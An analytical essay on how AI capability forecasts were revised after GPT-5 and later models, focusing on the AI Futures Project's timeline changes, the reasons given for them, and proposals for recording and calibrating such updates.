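OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people who had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were disappointed. On Epoch's capabilities index, though, it scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which had come out 58 days earlier. Epoch found that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, and at that pace the expected gain over 58 days was 2.2 points. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so users had seen much of the improvement before GPT-5 arrived.

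Whether a forecaster should have updated on the disappointment depended on what she had predicted. Suppose, using invented figures, that she had given a 30% chance to the view that much larger training runs would soon produce a jump. Suppose also that a model merely on trend had a 40% chance of appearing if that view was right and an 80% chance if it was wrong. She should then have cut her 30% to 18%. A forecaster who had simply extended the trend had little reason to change her forecast. Lowering benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 would probably have made them less accurate, since four of the five results in Epoch's review finished above the median forecast.

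One forecaster published new dates after GPT-5 and discussed them eight months later in the comments on an AI Futures Project update. The forecaster now expected full automation of AI research in early 2031, which another participant noted was about two years earlier than the date after GPT-5. The forecaster attributed the change to faster progress and a larger contribution from AI itself, but moved the date slightly later after checking the figures and remarked, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". The later models may well have justified most of the two-year change. But the forecast also changed on further thought, without any new results, so it was not precise enough for one product launch to move it reliably.

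### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has documented its changes of mind better than most forecasters. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. In December 2025 it released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

Most of that change had nothing to do with new AI systems. In the comparison that gives a five-year change, two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, partly because the group had found a bug and a neglected source of diminishing returns. About one year came from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and another from including the computing power that experiments need. Revised parameters accounted for the remaining year, including 0.6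 years because AI systems had progressed more slowly on long tasks than the old model had predicted. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, also listed what would change his mind. For instance, he would expect automation sooner if AI revenue quadrupled in 2026 and later if it only doubled. He wrote that private information suggested earlier dates, but that he would wait for more of it before updating. Carlsmith's argument about foreseeable updates implies that he should have made most of that update immediately.

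In April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates closer again. The milestone was now an "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would give up all its human programmers to keep. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had added data on three new models and switched to a newer version of METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5½. He had also reduced the length of task an automated coder must complete, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, citing "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model.

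The last change drew a complaint. *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026), an essay named after the system programmers use to record every change to their code, attributed about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift to it and asked, "Impressed how?" The estimate of half is plausible. Going from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which is 6 months of progress at his new doubling time and 9 at his old one. (His model also allows doublings to speed up, which would reduce both figures.)

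Being impressed by a model can be a legitimate reason to change a forecast. If a model that can reliably do only hour-long tasks already transforms programmers' work, a model may not need to manage three-year tasks before it can replace programmers. But the update did not spell out an argument like this, so outsiders couldn't check it. The update may also have counted the same evidence twice, because Opus 4.6 had already affected the forecast through the new time-horizon data and the faster doubling time.

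The essay proposed that forecasters record each change, and the reason for it, as they make it. A member of the group replied that the group could update its website more often, but was wary of the extra work. More frequent records would also make it easier to test whether the group's forecasts move too much. A median of late 2029 means a 50% chance by then, and the squared changes in a well-calibrated 50% forecast should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the outcome is known. If moving the median to mid-2028 raised that chance to 65% (an assumption), the April update contributed 0.0225, or 9% of that total. One such update is unremarkable, but eleven would account for nearly all of it.

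A later update in 2026 moved the dates only slightly earlier. By then the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The current uplift is very uncertain, though. The wait would be 13 months if it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 44 months if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest credible value.

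A reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra had affected the forecast. A member of the group thought it had not, because the forecast already assumed that more powerful models would arrive every few months. Astra was only slightly above Epoch's trend line, so most of its capabilities gave no reason to change the forecast's dates.
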